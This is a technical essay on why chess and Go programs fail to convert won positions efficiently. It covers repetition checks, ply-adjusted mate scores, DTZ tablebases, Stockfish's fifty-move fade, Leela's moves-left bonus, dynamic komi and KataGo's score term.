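Garrido Merchán's network for king and rook against king lost the rook for nothing in 58.5% of games, ran past a limit of 40 moves in 40.9% and gave mate in 0.57%. Its move brought mate closer in only 6.99% of positions. The results show that a program can remove every error that changes the outcome and still win fewer than one game in ten. They don't show how often Leela or Stockfish shuffles pieces without making progress, since people rarely build chess programs like this.

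### Why a program can repeat itself without noticing

Repetition ends many more games than the fifty-move rule, at least between people. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on programs that play like humans, reports that in a sample of about 712,000 Lichess games from March 2014, 0.79% ended by threefold repetition and 0.03% by the fifty-move rule. In a later sample, the shares were 1.34% and 0.02%. These counts include games that were level anyway, so they don't measure how many won games the rules turned into draws.

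A program that receives only the current position cannot determine whether that position has occurred before. The network of Ruoss and colleagues receives the count for the fifty-move rule but no earlier positions. Even for that rule, it probably had few examples to learn from. If fifty-move draws were as common in its training data as in the *UniMaia* samples, they ended only about 2,000 to 3,000 of the 10 million games.

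Ruoss and colleagues dealt with repetition by adding a check outside the network. Before each move, the program compares the possible next positions with the game so far. If a move would complete a threefold repetition, the program replaces that move's win percentage with 50%, the value of a draw. The program then avoids the repetition when it is winning, because almost any other move scores higher, and chooses it when it is losing.

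The check covers only the program's own next move, which is not enough even in the king-and-queen example. There, Black's king move back to e8 completes the repetition. The positions after White's moves have each occurred only twice, so the check never changes a score.

Looking at Black's replies as well would solve this case, but some repetitions become unavoidable much earlier. Suppose the opponent can check the program's king on every turn, and the king can only step back and forth between two squares. By the time the third repetition is one move away, the program has no other legal move. It needed to avoid the position in which the checks began, and without search it can do that only if its network has learned to score that position as a draw. Hamara and colleagues report that SOLIS, which also ignores earlier moves, let Stockfish draw another won game by repetition.

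Leela Chess Zero's network receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one, according to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the program's settings list. The king's round trip takes four plies, so it fits within this history. By default, the search also scores a position as a draw when it occurs for the second time within the search tree. In the king-and-queen example, the search has to look only four plies ahead to find the second occurrence, but eight to find the third. Each line that returns to the starting position then counts as a draw and lowers the average for the king move, while the mating move keeps its full score.

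This protection is incomplete. Leela stores the network's evaluations to save time, and with the default settings it may reuse a stored evaluation for the same position with a different history. Leela can also shuffle its pieces without repeating a position, and then only the fifty-move rule stops it.

Treating a second occurrence as a draw can end a game that is still won, but only if the winning side has let a position repeat unnecessarily. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) proves that a player never needs to repeat a position in order to win. Let H(P) be the highest fifty-move count at which a position P is still won, and suppose the winning side always chooses a move that would win even if the count already stood at H(P). A move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move adds one to the count, and the new position must still be won at this higher count, so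 its H is at least one higher than before. The same holds after the opponent's moves, because none of them can escape the loss. H therefore keeps rising, and no position can come back. A capture or pawn move resets the count, but it also makes the earlier positions impossible to reach again.

### What a move is worth to a fallible player

The tablebase studies and the survival formula judge a move in different ways. A tablebase gives its value if both sides play perfectly afterwards. Garrido Merchán writes this value as v(s), which is +1 if the side to move in position s can force a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a player's strategy σ chooses the move σ(s), and T(s, σ(s)) is the position after that move, the strategy never gives anything away when

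−v(T(s, σ(s))) = v(s) for every position s

The minus sign is there because it is now the opponent's turn to move. In Nim, this condition is enough to win from any won position, because every move removes something from a pile and the game has to end. Chess has no such guarantee, and the queen network fails to win most of its games even though it meets the condition in all 144,508 positions.

The alternative is to estimate how often this particular player will win after the move, given the errors it is likely to make. In the random walk, the program starts 10 moves from mate and can move to a position 9 or 11 moves from mate. The table compares the two choices.

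| How the move is valued | Mate 9 moves away | Mate 11 moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play afterwards | 100% | 100% |
| Aimless play, 0.1% error chance, no move limit | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| Aimless play, no errors, 49 moves left | 20.3% | 11.9% |

The detour doesn't change the result if play is perfect afterwards, because a perfect player can always make up the lost ground. Under the fifty-move rule, this holds until too few moves remain to win. In Browne's games, a perfect player could have taken over after 19 wasted moves and still won, but not after 20. A score based on perfect play would not drop until the win was gone. For the aimless player, even one step in the wrong direction lowers the chance of winning, and lowers it much more when the number of moves is limited.

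Valuing a move by the player's own results doesn't always favour the shortest win. If a player has a 1% chance of error on each move of a mate in 5, the mate succeeds 95.1% of the time, while a mate in 20 with a 0.1% chance per move succeeds 98.0% of the time. The longer route is better for this player, provided the draw rules allow enough moves. Anderson and colleagues discuss a similar refinement for drawn positions, where a player may prefer the move that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong, even though a tablebase rates the alternatives as equal.

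Ruoss and colleagues' network never learned from the results of its own games. Its label for a forced mate is 100%, the value under perfect play, even though the network itself may not find the mate. AlphaZero and Leela learn from games they play against themselves, so their training results include their own errors and the draws that delay causes.

But a stronger program makes fewer errors, so delay reduces its chance of winning by less. For the strong Leela network without search, taking 20 moves to mate instead of one lowers the chance of keeping the win by about 4 percentage points, assuming a constant error rate of 0.23% per move. With 400 simulations per move, the difference is about 0.07 percentage points, which the network's ordinary prediction errors can easily hide. A program this reliable can still spend fifty moves without making progress unless something else in its scores favours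 the faster win.

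## Counting the moves to the end

The oldest way to make a program prefer a faster win is to score nearer wins slightly higher. Arthur Samuel of IBM described this method in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program saved positions from its games with the scores its search had found for them, and reused those scores when a later search reached the same positions. If both searches went three plies deep, the second could in effect reach six.

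This memory eventually made all winning moves look the same. Samuel's example is two kings against one, an ending that the stronger side can win from nearly every position. Once the program had saved all these positions as wins, every move led to a saved win, even if only one was on the direct route to the end of the game.

Samuel first had the program record the number of plies behind each score and use that number to choose between equal scores. In the later version, the program reduced each score slightly for every ply it passed the score back. Suppose that a win is worth 1,000 and each ply takes off one point. A saved position five plies from the win is worth 995, and one nine plies away is worth 991. If the program can reach either position in three plies, their scores fall to 992 and 988, so it heads for the nearer win. Losing scores shrink towards zero in the same way, so a losing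 program chooses the longest defence.

Samuel called this a "sense of direction". Several early attempts at learning had failed for lack of it, and he considered it very important even for a program that doesn't learn.

### Subtracting the ply

Chess programs usually count from the position on the board. In the version that the UC Irvine notes give, the program keeps a variable called ply, which is zero at the current position and rises by one with each move the search makes. A finished game then scores

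WIN − ply, if the player to move has won

−WIN + ply, if the player to move has lost

In chess, the player to move after checkmate is always the loser, so only the second line applies. The search reverses the sign whenever it passes a score back from one player to the other.

With WIN set to 1,000, the two choices in the king-and-queen example no longer tie. The queen move gives mate at ply 1, which scores −999 for Black and therefore 999 for White. The king move to e6 delays mate until ply 3 and scores 997, so White plays the queen move.

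A mate in 5 takes nine plies and scores 991. If the program searches every line to that depth, it will find the mate, and on its next turn it needs only seven plies to find the rest. The score rises by at least two points a turn until the game ends. A program that skips unpromising lines has no such guarantee, because it may overlook the rest of a mate it found a move earlier.

WIN must also be large enough that even the slowest forced win outscores any ordinary advantage. If the search never goes deeper than 100 plies, wins score between 900 and 1,000, so the evaluation of an unfinished game must stay below 900.

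The hash table, where a program stores the positions it has already searched and their scores, also complicates scoring. Suppose the program reaches a position at ply 2, finds mate three plies later, at ply 5, and stores a score of 995. If it reaches the same position at ply 6 after a detour, mate would come at ply 9 and should score 991, but the table still holds 995. The detour looks as good as the direct route, so the program may start to shuffle again.

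The solution is to store the distance to the end of the game from the position itself. The program adds the current ply before storing a winning score. At ply 2, 995 becomes 995 + 2 = 997, which means a win in three plies however the program reached the position. When it retrieves the score at ply 6, it subtracts the new ply and gets 997 − 6 = 991. For losing scores, it subtracts the ply when storing and adds it when retrieving. Samuel's method needs no correction because its scores shrink as they are passed back, so they already measure the distance from each position.

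Othello programs don't need the ply adjustment. Every move fills a square, so a winning player can't repeat positions, and the game will end soon enough whichever winning move the program picks.

### A number that has to fall

Both methods work because a whole number can't fall forever without going below zero. Suppose each won position with White to move has a whole number N, which is never negative, and White can always choose a move that keeps the win and makes N smaller by White's next turn, whatever Black replies. If White always plays such a move, the game must end in a win for White. If N starts at 30, this takes at most 30 turns.

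Distance to mate is a number of this kind. If it is 19 plies, White has a move that leaves 18, and Black's reply then leaves at most 17. If White keeps choosing such moves, the distance falls by at least two plies a turn, and White mates within ten moves.

Neither the label "won" nor a win percentage measures progress toward the end of the game. The label is the same before and after a wasted move, and the percentage can go from 99.4% to 99.6% and back while the pieces return to their old squares.

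The number can measure something other than the distance to mate. In Othello, the number of empty squares falls with every move, good or bad, as does the number of objects left in the piles in Nim. In Huberman's chess endings, the definitions of "better" positions played a similar part.

### What a tablebase counts

An endgame tablebase can supply the number directly, but only if its builders stored it. Most engines now use Ronald de Man's Syzygy tablebases, which have two files for each combination of pieces. The first file holds only the result of each position. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an engine reads this file very often during a search to decide which endings to aim for. The second file holds a distance, which the engine uses to finish the ending once it is on the board. This file is optional, but Lichess warns that engines need it to convert complicated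 endings reliably.

That distance is the number of plies to the next capture or pawn move, or to checkmate if that comes first. Programmers call it DTZ, for distance to zeroing, because a capture or pawn move resets the fifty-move count to zero. The table compares it with the other two measures.

| What the tablebase stores | Falls with every correct winning move? | Fifty-move rule |
|---|---|---|
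| Win, draw or loss | No | Syzygy's labels allow for it, assuming that the count starts at zero |
| Distance to mate | Yes | Ignores it |
| Distance to the next capture or pawn move | Yes, but it can rise again after that move | Syzygy's distances keep the win within the limit |

A program that minimizes distance to mate can draw a long ending it could have won. Suppose the shortest mate takes 60 moves without a capture or pawn move, and a slower one takes 75 moves but includes a capture at move 40. A program that follows the shortest mate will let the opponent claim a draw after 50 moves. A program that uses DTZ, the distance to the next capture or pawn move, would head for the capture, which restarts the fifty-move count. Positions that are won only if the fifty-move rule does not apply are called "cursed" wins. Stockfish's release notes describe them as relevant only to correspondence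 chess played without the rule.

DTZ can jump from 1 to 60 after a capture, so it may seem to break the falling-number principle. But a game has room for only so many captures and pawn moves. Let M be the number of pieces other than kings, plus the number of single steps that all the pawns together still need to reach the far side. In an ending with a rook and a white pawn on e5 against a rook, M is 3 + 3 = 6. Every capture or pawn move lowers M by at least one, and nothing raises it. In a position that White can win within the fifty-move rule, DTZ is at most 100. The number

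101 × M + DTZ

therefore falls on every turn. If neither side captures or moves a pawn, DTZ falls by at least two. If either side does, the first term falls by at least 101, while DTZ can rise by no more than 99.

A program that always minimises DTZ will therefore win, as python-chess' guide *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* confirms, though not always by the most direct route. Its play can look strange because a capture by either side resets the count, so giving away a rook counts as progress if the opponent has to take it and the remaining pieces still win. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, de Man suggested in 2013 that the engine should search normally among the winning moves and switch to DTZ only when repetitions or a high fifty-move count show that it is not making progress.

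One reason to accept DTZ's longer routes to mate is that its tables are smaller. Syzygy's seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, while the older Lomonosov tables, which hold distance to mate, take up 100 terabytes.

Engines can also count the moves to the tablebase itself. According to its documentation, Stockfish since version 16 reports an advantage of 200 pawns when it can force a won tablebase position, minus one centipawn for each ply needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 therefore means 50 plies. This is the same ply adjustment used for checkmate, applied to reaching the tablebase. It helps the engine reach the won ending but can't guide it further, because once the position is in the tablebase there are no plies left to subtract. From then on the engine needs the distance file or a mate within reach of its search.

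### Perfect labels and aimless play

A program that has only the win, draw and loss labels can avoid every error that changes the outcome and still move its pieces back and forth without progress. With a queen against a bare king, it can reject the moves that allow stalemate or lose the queen, but dozens of other moves remain, all labelled as wins. Haworth and Andrist's imaginary player avoided the same kinds of error, yet it rarely won with a queen against a rook within fifty moves.

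The labels can even make play worse. *Tablebase support and Leela weirdness in endgame* (2018), a post by Leela Chess Zero's developers, describes this happening after they added tablebase support without DTZ. With seven pieces on the board, Leela might estimate its winning chance at 99%. If it could give up material to reach a six-piece position that the tablebase labelled as won, it would do so, because the label counted as 100%. It then had to win the new position without the tablebase's guidance, which could be much harder than winning the old one. The developers wrote that such games were not rare, and that some ended in draws or losses that Leela would have avoided with no tablebases at all. They considered asking the organisers of a computer tournament to switch the tablebases off.

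The mistake came from comparing the 99%, an estimate of how Leela's own game would end, with the 100%, which was the result of perfect play by somebody else.

Users have reported milder cases. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one player complained that a recent Leela network with Syzygy tablebases loaded played a basic queen ending "in a completely aimless manner" and took as long as possible to win. Another user replied that Leela did win such endings, but tended to shuffle its pieces until just before the fifty-move limit. These are anecdotes about a few games, and the first user did not say whether the DTZ files were installed.

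People who replied blamed the way the developers had trained that series of networks. Once a training game reached a position with five pieces, the developers replaced its final result with the tablebase result. This gave the network more accurate results to learn from but removed any penalty for shuffling, since a game that ended in a fifty-move draw still counted as a win. De Man's suggestion could produce the same pattern without any fault in the training, because a program that switches to DTZ only when the count is high will shuffle for a while and then finish the game.

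Posters in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020) also accused Leela of "trolling" its opponents in won endings, and one noted that a version of the engine Komodo with Monte Carlo tree search did the same. Another answered that a tournament program has no reason to mate in 10 moves rather than 30, but that tables with distance to mate might make the habit less noticeable. Dietrich Kappe, who trained a network specially for endgames, wrote in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) that Leela's endgame results were "quite good" and only its style was not. If he was right, most of the shuffling made games longer without changing their results.

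Leela now has an option, SyzygyFastPlay, for users who want a quicker finish. It is off by default. According to Lc0's settings list, it uses the DTZ files to find the winning moves with the shortest distance and restricts the network to those. In king and queen against king, the winner has nothing to capture and no pawn to move, so DTZ equals distance to mate and the option should produce the fastest win. In other endings it shortens the game, but not always as much as possible.

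### Fading the score as the fifty-move count rises

Most won positions have too many pieces for a tablebase and no mate within reach of the search. Stockfish has a partial remedy for these. It reduces its evaluation as the fifty-move count goes up, so that an advantage is worth less the longer the engine does nothing with it. In a copy of Stockfish's evaluation code from April 2026, the rule is

new evaluation = evaluation × (1 − c / 199)

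where c is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. An evaluation of 500 falls to about 450 after 20 quiet plies, 374 after 50 and 251 after 99. The developers retune the divisor from time to time. It was 212 in November 2025, and it may have changed again in Stockfish 19, the release of September 2026, which uses a new network.

To see how this encourages progress, suppose White can either make a quiet king move, which keeps the evaluation at 500, or push a pawn, which lowers it to 450 but resets the count. If the king move brings the count to 5, it scores 500 × (1 − 5/199), or about 487, and White prefers it. If it brings the count to 60, it scores only 349, and White pushes the pawn. White switches to the pawn push once the king move would bring the count to 20.

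The calculation assumes that the engine evaluates the position straight after the move, but it actually evaluates positions at the end of long lines, each with its own count, so the effect begins much earlier. Stéphane Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, described an earlier form of the rule. After more than four quiet moves in a row with an advantage, Stockfish would try to move a pawn or exchange a piece, and its search then found the consequences sooner. But the engine can also put the pawn push at the end of its planned line, where it resets the count just as well, so the rule rewards plans that make progress at some point without forcing the engine to start now.

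The rule also does not distinguish good progress from bad. In May 2020, Nicolet (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200514-1834*, moved the count from one part of the evaluation formula to another after games in which Stockfish had moved a pawn in a blocked position and blundered into a lost endgame. The next month, Nicolet (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200610-1107*, replaced that version with a direct reduction of the whole evaluation, partly because the previous formula could, in rare positions, raise the score of a shuffling engine. In 37,376 test games at the slower of two speeds, the new version won 4,816 and lost 4,543 against the old one, a small gain in overall strength. The test did not count how many won games each version failed to finish.

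Engine programmers disagree about how far the score should fall. Stockfish's evaluation once faded to zero as the count approached 100 plies. Automated tuning then changed the rule so that only about half disappears, and later tuning kept it that way, according to a poster called syzygy in the 2025 forum thread *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?* The poster guessed that an engine may be improving its position slowly, and a steeper fade would make it act too soon. In the same thread, H. G. Muller reported that making engines aware of the fifty-move rule had only made them weaker. Muller argued that an engine that can't make progress probably has no real advantage, and that it makes silly sacrifices to avoid the approaching draw, after which it often loses. Muller's own engine, Joker, starts to reward pawn moves after 50 quiet plies but will accept the draw if none of them works.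 Rasmus Althoff's engine leaves the evaluation alone for 40 plies and then reduces it steadily to 10% at 100. Althoff called this a matter of style more than strength.

A score that fades the longer an engine goes without progress is a weaker guide than a count of the moves left, because it doesn't show how far the engine has to go. In king and queen against king, every safe move by the stronger side adds one to the count of moves without progress. All the scores therefore fade equally, and the engine has to find the mate without help from the rule.

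The count causes a second problem with the hash table. Suppose Stockfish stores a position as mate in 10, with no capture or pawn move on the way. If it reaches the position with a count of 20, the mate is real. With a count of 85, the game is drawn before the mate. The stored entry is the same in both cases, because entries do not include the count. A change listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20191112-0009* (2019) makes the engine search again when the fifty-move draw would come sooner than the stored mate. In January 2020, joergoster added a further correction after Stockfish blundered in a tournament game close to the fifty-move limit (*Dev Builds » 20200109-1848*, 2020). Storing the count with every position would be more thorough, but it generally makes the engine weaker.

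### When the end is out of sight

Subtracting the ply from the score has no effect until the search finds a win, and a program that examines every line can seldom find a mate that takes more than 5 moves. SOLIS searched three plies in the game where it never promoted its pawn, so this could have helped it only when there was a mate in 2 or less.

Tablebases reach much further, but only when seven or fewer pieces are left. Some programmers partly make up for this limit by changing the search. Kappe mentions Scorpio, an engine that switches to alpha-beta search when nine pieces are left so that it can finish the game quickly.

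Samuel faced the same gap in 1959, since his program looked at least three plies ahead in the opening and never more than twenty. When its search didn't reach the end of the game, the program relied on intermediate goals, the most important of which was to have more pieces than the opponent. Samuel calculated this advantage so that an even exchange raised the score of the side that was ahead. The program therefore tended to trade pieces when it was winning, which brought the end closer. But this works only while there is something to trade, so with two kings against one, the program again needed the count of plies.

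Preferring the nearer win is harder for Ruoss and colleagues' network than for any of these programs, because it plays without search or tablebases and so has no ply to subtract and no distance to look up. To do so, it has to learn to estimate the distance during training.

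## Rewarding shorter or larger wins in learned players

A program that can't calculate to the end of a game can learn from finished games. Their records show how many moves were left after each position and, in a game like Go, how many points the winner won by. A network that learns to predict these numbers lets the program choose between moves that win equally often.

### Discounting

Discounting multiplies the value of a win by a number g, slightly below 1, for each move the win takes. If a win is worth 1 and a program has a chance p of winning in n moves, that route is worth

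value = p × g^n

With g = 0.99, a certain win in 5 moves is worth 0.951 and a certain win in 20 moves is worth 0.818, so the two no longer tie.

The ply-adjusted score in a search ranks only wins that the search has found. Discounting also applies to wins that are merely probable, so a program may accept a lower chance of winning for a faster win. Suppose a 5-move route wins 95% of the time and a 20-move route wins 99.9% of the time. With a discount factor of g = 0.99, the first is worth 0.903 and the second 0.817, so the program chooses the riskier route. With g = 0.9999, the values are 0.950 and 0.997, so it chooses the safer one. The program prefers the safer route when g is above about 0.9967.

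The program would take large risks at the lower value of g. With g at 0.99, it would take the 5-move route even if that route won only 86% of the time. With g at 0.9999, it would do so only if the route won more than about 99.75% of the time.

With g = 1 − e, the formula has the same form as the survival formula for a player with a constant chance e of throwing away the win on each move. If a network's labels assume perfect play, discounting them by the program's own error rate gives a rough forecast of its results. For the strong Leela network without search, which erred in 0.23% of the tested positions, g would be 0.9977. But if the winning chances already allow for the program's mistakes, discounting counts those mistakes twice, and any further discount only expresses a preference for faster wins.

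A discount very close to 1 is safe, but its effect is hard to learn. With g = 0.9999, one extra move lowers the value of a win by only 0.01 percentage points, which a network's prediction errors can easily hide. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has 128 bins, and every mate in up to 78 moves would still fall into the last one.

With g = 0.99, mates in 1 to 25 moves would all fall into different bins, but a mate in 1 would have a label of 99%, while a lead of 14 pawns without a known mate would keep its higher label of 99.43%. A mate in 20 would have about the same label as a lead of four pawns. Stockfish's centipawn scores don't measure how long the win will take, so the leads have no matching discount.

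Programs that learn from their own games don't have this problem. Every training game has an end, so the programmer can discount the result at each position by the number of moves that followed.

The effect of discounting also depends on how results are scored. If a loss is −1, a draw 0 and a win +1, discounting moves both wins and losses towards zero, so a losing program gains by holding out longer. If a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1, all losses stay at zero, and the program gains nothing by holding out. Worse, on this scale, if the draw keeps its full value and g is 0.99, a certain win that takes 69 moves or more is worth less than a draw.

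### Leela's moves-left output

Leela Chess Zero's developers kept the value of a win unchanged and added a separate estimate of how long the game would last. By then, users had complained for years about Leela's slow wins. In the forum thread *Endgame analysis*, one user advised against using Leela's newer networks to study endings, because they could miss the best move and throw away the win when there were many ways to win. In one game from June 2020, Leela had an overwhelming position against Stockfish 11 after 30 moves but took over 180 more moves to give mate. When Stockfish played out the same position from move 31, White gave mate on move 52.

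Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced the new output in May as the "moves left head". A head is part of a neural network that produces one kind of output. Leela's other heads predict the result and the probability of each move. The developers hoped the new head would reduce shuffling by steering the search towards shorter wins. They also planned to use it to manage the engine's time and to show users how long a game might last.

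Haque and colleagues describe the output as predicting how many plies are left in the game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, it was simple to add because the self-play training games already contain the information. If a training game lasted 120 plies, the position after 80 plies gets the label 40.

The estimate therefore describes how long Leela's own games last, which may be much longer than the distance to mate. If Leela usually takes 60 moves to win a type of position that is mate in 10, the network will learn to predict about 60. The developers hoped to shorten the training games too, by using the estimate to choose moves in them. Later networks would then learn both which moves to play and how long a win should take from games with less shuffling.

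The moves-left estimate contains prediction errors, so unlike the distance to mate, it doesn't always fall when the winner plays the right move. If these errors are several plies, the estimate can't reliably distinguish a move that brings mate one move closer from one that wastes time. It is more useful when one move would shorten the game by 20 or 30 plies.

### How the bonus works

Leela's search uses the estimate only when the result is fairly clear. The default threshold in Lc0's settings list is an average result, Q, of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to +1. Over 100 games, that could mean either 80 wins and 20 draws or 90 wins and 10 losses, though Leela's networks have also predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation*.

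Above the threshold, the search adds a bonus to the score of a move that should shorten the game and takes away from the score of a move that should lengthen it. Below −0.80, it does the reverse, so that Leela loses as slowly as possible. Let d be the number of plies that a winning move is expected to save, s the slope and m the maximum effect. As the settings list describes it, the calculation is

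bonus = (s × d, limited to the range from −m to +m) × (1.65 × |Q| − 0.65 × Q²)

The second factor is 1 when Q is 1 and smaller when the win is less certain. The default for m is 0.03.

The list gives the default slope as 0.00, which would switch the bonus off, but this figure is probably rounded. The same list gives the search's exploration parameter as 1.75, while Sandmann and colleagues give it as 1.745. The default slope is therefore probably a positive number below 0.005.

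The developers have used much stronger settings in competition. In the final match of season 21 of TCEC, a computer chess tournament, Leela Chess Zero played with a slope of 0.0088 and a maximum effect of 0.1. With these settings, each ply saved adds 0.0088 until the bonus reaches its limit at about 11 plies.

The two routes from the discounting example show the effect of the limit. Suppose the games that Leela fails to win are draws, so the quick move has a Q of 0.95 and the slow move a Q of 0.999. If the current estimate matches the length of the slow route, the slow move gets no bonus, while the quick move saves 15 moves, or 30 plies.

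With the tournament settings, the quick move's bonus would be 30 × 0.0088 = 0.264, but the limit reduces it to 0.1. The second factor is almost 1 because the position's Q is close to 1. The quick move scores 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05 against 0.999 for the slow one, so the bonus puts the risky move ahead. With the default limit of 0.03, the quick move scores at most 0.98, and the slow move stays ahead.

If the games not won are draws, the default limit therefore means that a faster move can be preferred when its winning chance is at most 3 percentage points lower than that of a move that leaves the game's length unchanged. If the alternative lengthens the game, it can itself lose up to 0.03, so the limit rises to 6 points. Discounting has no such limit, and with g = 0.99, saving 100 moves would justify giving up 63% of the winning chance.

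Even a small bonus can break the ties that arise in Monte Carlo tree search. In the earlier example, the search never came to prefer a quick win with a prior of 0.2 to an equally scored slow win with a prior of 0.8. With a bonus of 0.03, the quick move overtakes the slow one after about 4,900 visits. With a bonus of 0.1, this takes only about 440. (Both figures hold the exploration parameter at 1.745.)

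The threshold needs adjusting when Leela plays for a win against a weaker opponent. A setting called contempt changes its predictions to account for the difference in strength, which can raise Q in a position that is only slightly better. The developers recommend a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 with extreme contempt settings. They don't explain why, but a higher threshold would keep the bonus from encouraging a quick finish before the game is won.

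### Did it shorten Leela's games?

The evidence that the moves-left output helps is anecdotal. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length* (2021), Brian Richardson wrote that it did not seem to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce its "trolling" in endings. Richardson gave no figures. Smith (2021) started a discussion titled *KataGo* on Leela's own forum about borrowing ideas from a Go program. One participant answered that the moves-left output was already an idea of this kind, but that the project lacked the measurements and experiments to tell whether it had helped.

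Haque and colleagues tested version 0.27 of the engine, which already supported the output, but their error rates can't show whether the output shortened the wins.

A direct test would be to start many games from the same won positions, with the bonus switched on in half of them, and compare how long the wins took and how many games were drawn. An overall match result would be much less informative, because most games between strong engines depend on who gets a winning position, and an engine that rarely spoils one can win much faster without scoring more points.

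A participant in OliverBr's thread on Leela's endgames suggested choosing at random between moves with the same winning chance. This would make exact repetitions less likely, but Leela would then play something like the random walk described earlier, which failed to reach mate within fifty moves 84% of the time. Another participant expected the slow wins to disappear as hardware improved, but the longer search that better hardware allows doesn't help if all the moves still have equal results.

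### Giving away points in Go

Go programs behave in a related way, although it doesn't make their games longer. At the end of a game of Go, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The player who moves second also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation. The player with more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50.

A program that maximises only its chance of winning therefore gains little by defending a large lead. Suppose it is 30 points ahead, and its uncertainty about the final margin follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. It will win 99.87% of the time. If it gives up 5 points, it will still win 99.38% of the time. This difference of half a percentage point can easily be smaller than the noise in the search, so the program may give up the points for nothing.

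Such losses often correct themselves. As the lead shrinks, each further point lost lowers the winning chance by more, so the program starts to choose its moves more carefully and may then win by a very small margin. When a chess program shuffles its pieces, however, its winning chance can stay close to 100% until the draw is almost unavoidable.

Giving up points can even be the best play. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that strong players of many strategy games prefer simple moves when they are winning. Suppose a program leads by 10.5 points with a standard deviation of 5, which gives it a 98.2% chance of winning. If it gave up 6 points to settle the last disputed area, its lead would shrink to 4.5 points, but the standard deviation would fall to 1 and its chance of winning would rise above 99.99%.

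But this assumes that the program's estimate of its lead is right. Suppose it has misjudged a group of stones and its real lead is 6 points smaller. If it keeps the disputed area open, it leads by 4.5 points and still wins about 82% of the time. If it settles the area, it is 1.5 points behind and wins only about 7% of the time. The points it gives up by settling don't matter when its estimate is accurate, but they would have protected it against this mistake.

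Handicap games make this weakness worse. The weaker player places extra stones before the game begins, so a program that receives a handicap starts with a large lead over a stronger opponent. If it simulates games as though both sides were equally skilled, it wins nearly all of them. The program then makes moves that achieve little, and the opponent gradually catches up.

### Dynamic komi

One remedy is dynamic komi, which changes the points handicap inside the search so that the game looks close again. If the program is 30 points ahead, the search can subtract 30 points from its score in every simulated game, without changing the real score.

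In the earlier example, the program would now win half of its simulated games. A move that gives up 5 points would lower this to 31%. This drop is 19 percentage points instead of half a percentage point, so the search can easily detect the mistake.

The Go program Pachi used this method in 2011. It divided the search for each move into short stretches and checked the winning rate after each one. It raised the handicap against itself by one point if the rate was above 50% and lowered it by one point if the rate fell below 45%.

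Near the end of a game, this rule can make the handicap jump back and forth. A program certain to win by 12 points wins every simulated game with a handicap of 11 and loses every one with a handicap of 13. Pachi therefore recorded the lowest handicap at which its winning rate had fallen below 45%, and kept all later handicaps below it.

Pachi's developers also tried adjusting the handicap by the average score of the simulated games. This version won only 46% of its games against Pachi without dynamic komi. The version based on the winning rate did better, especially with more time.

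| Time per game | Games won against Pachi without dynamic komi |
|---|---|
| 3.6 minutes | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| 10 minutes | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| 20 minutes | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| 30 minutes | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The same version won 29.0% of even games against another program, GNU Go, compared with 27.3% without dynamic komi, a difference well within the margin of error. The gains in handicap games were larger. A simpler method subtracted about 7 points for each handicap stone and reduced this steadily to zero over the first 200 moves. It also helped when Pachi received a handicap, but not when it gave one.

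Many Go programmers had been sceptical of dynamic komi because it deliberately gives the search a wrong score. If a program is 30 points ahead and the search subtracts 30, a line that wins by 10 counts as a loss. The program may then risk a safe win to gain points it doesn't need. Pachi's results suggest that the benefit of distinguishing between moves can outweigh this risk, at least for a program that uses noisy simulated games to choose its moves.

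### KataGo's score term

KataGo, the Go program that Wu describes, leaves the real score unchanged and gives the size of the win a small value of its own. Its search maximises the sum of two terms. The first is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second depends on the final margin x, in points:

score term = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, which is 19 at full size, and c sets how much the margin matters. In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 for the first two days and 0.4 after that. The curve is centred on x₀, which KataGo sets at the start of each search to the margin its network predicts for the current position.

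The arctangent rises steeply near its centre and flattens further out, so the score term stays between −c and +c. With c = 0.4, a certain win is worth at least 0.6 and a certain loss at most −0.6, whatever the margin.

A program that maximised only points could give up a certain win. Suppose it can either win for certain by half a point or take a gamble that wins by 100 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The gamble is worth 16 points on average, so the program would take it and lose 80% of the time. In KataGo's formula, the gamble scores at most −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, while the certain win scores at least 0.6.

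Centring the curve on the predicted margin keeps it useful when one side is far ahead. On a full-size board with c = 0.4, an extra point near the centre raises the total by about 0.013. Since the first term covers a range of 2, this is equivalent to raising the winning chance by about 0.67 percentage points. If the centre stayed at zero, an extra point would be equivalent to only about 0.19 percentage points with a lead of 30 and 0.06 with a lead of 60, so the program would find it almost as hard as before to choose between moves that win easily.

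Wu's second reason is that the curve is steepest near the predicted margin, so it rewards small gains that are likely to succeed. A gain of 60 points counts for much less than 60 times a gain of one point, so a small chance of it adds little to a move's value. A small risk of losing many points likewise subtracts little in a game that the program will win anyway.

The final margin is uncertain during the search, so KataGo's network predicts its mean and standard deviation. The program then averages the score term over a normal distribution with these values, using precomputed results for speed.

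The score term can still lead KataGo to choose a move with a lower chance of winning. Suppose one move keeps the predicted margin and wins 96% of the time, while another gives up 5 points and wins 99% of the time. If the predicted margins were exact, the first would score 0.92 + 0 = 0.92 and the second 0.98 − 0.066 = 0.914, so KataGo would choose the first. Averaging over uncertain margins weakens the score term and could reverse such a close decision. Leela's bonus involves the same kind of trade, but its default limit is much lower.

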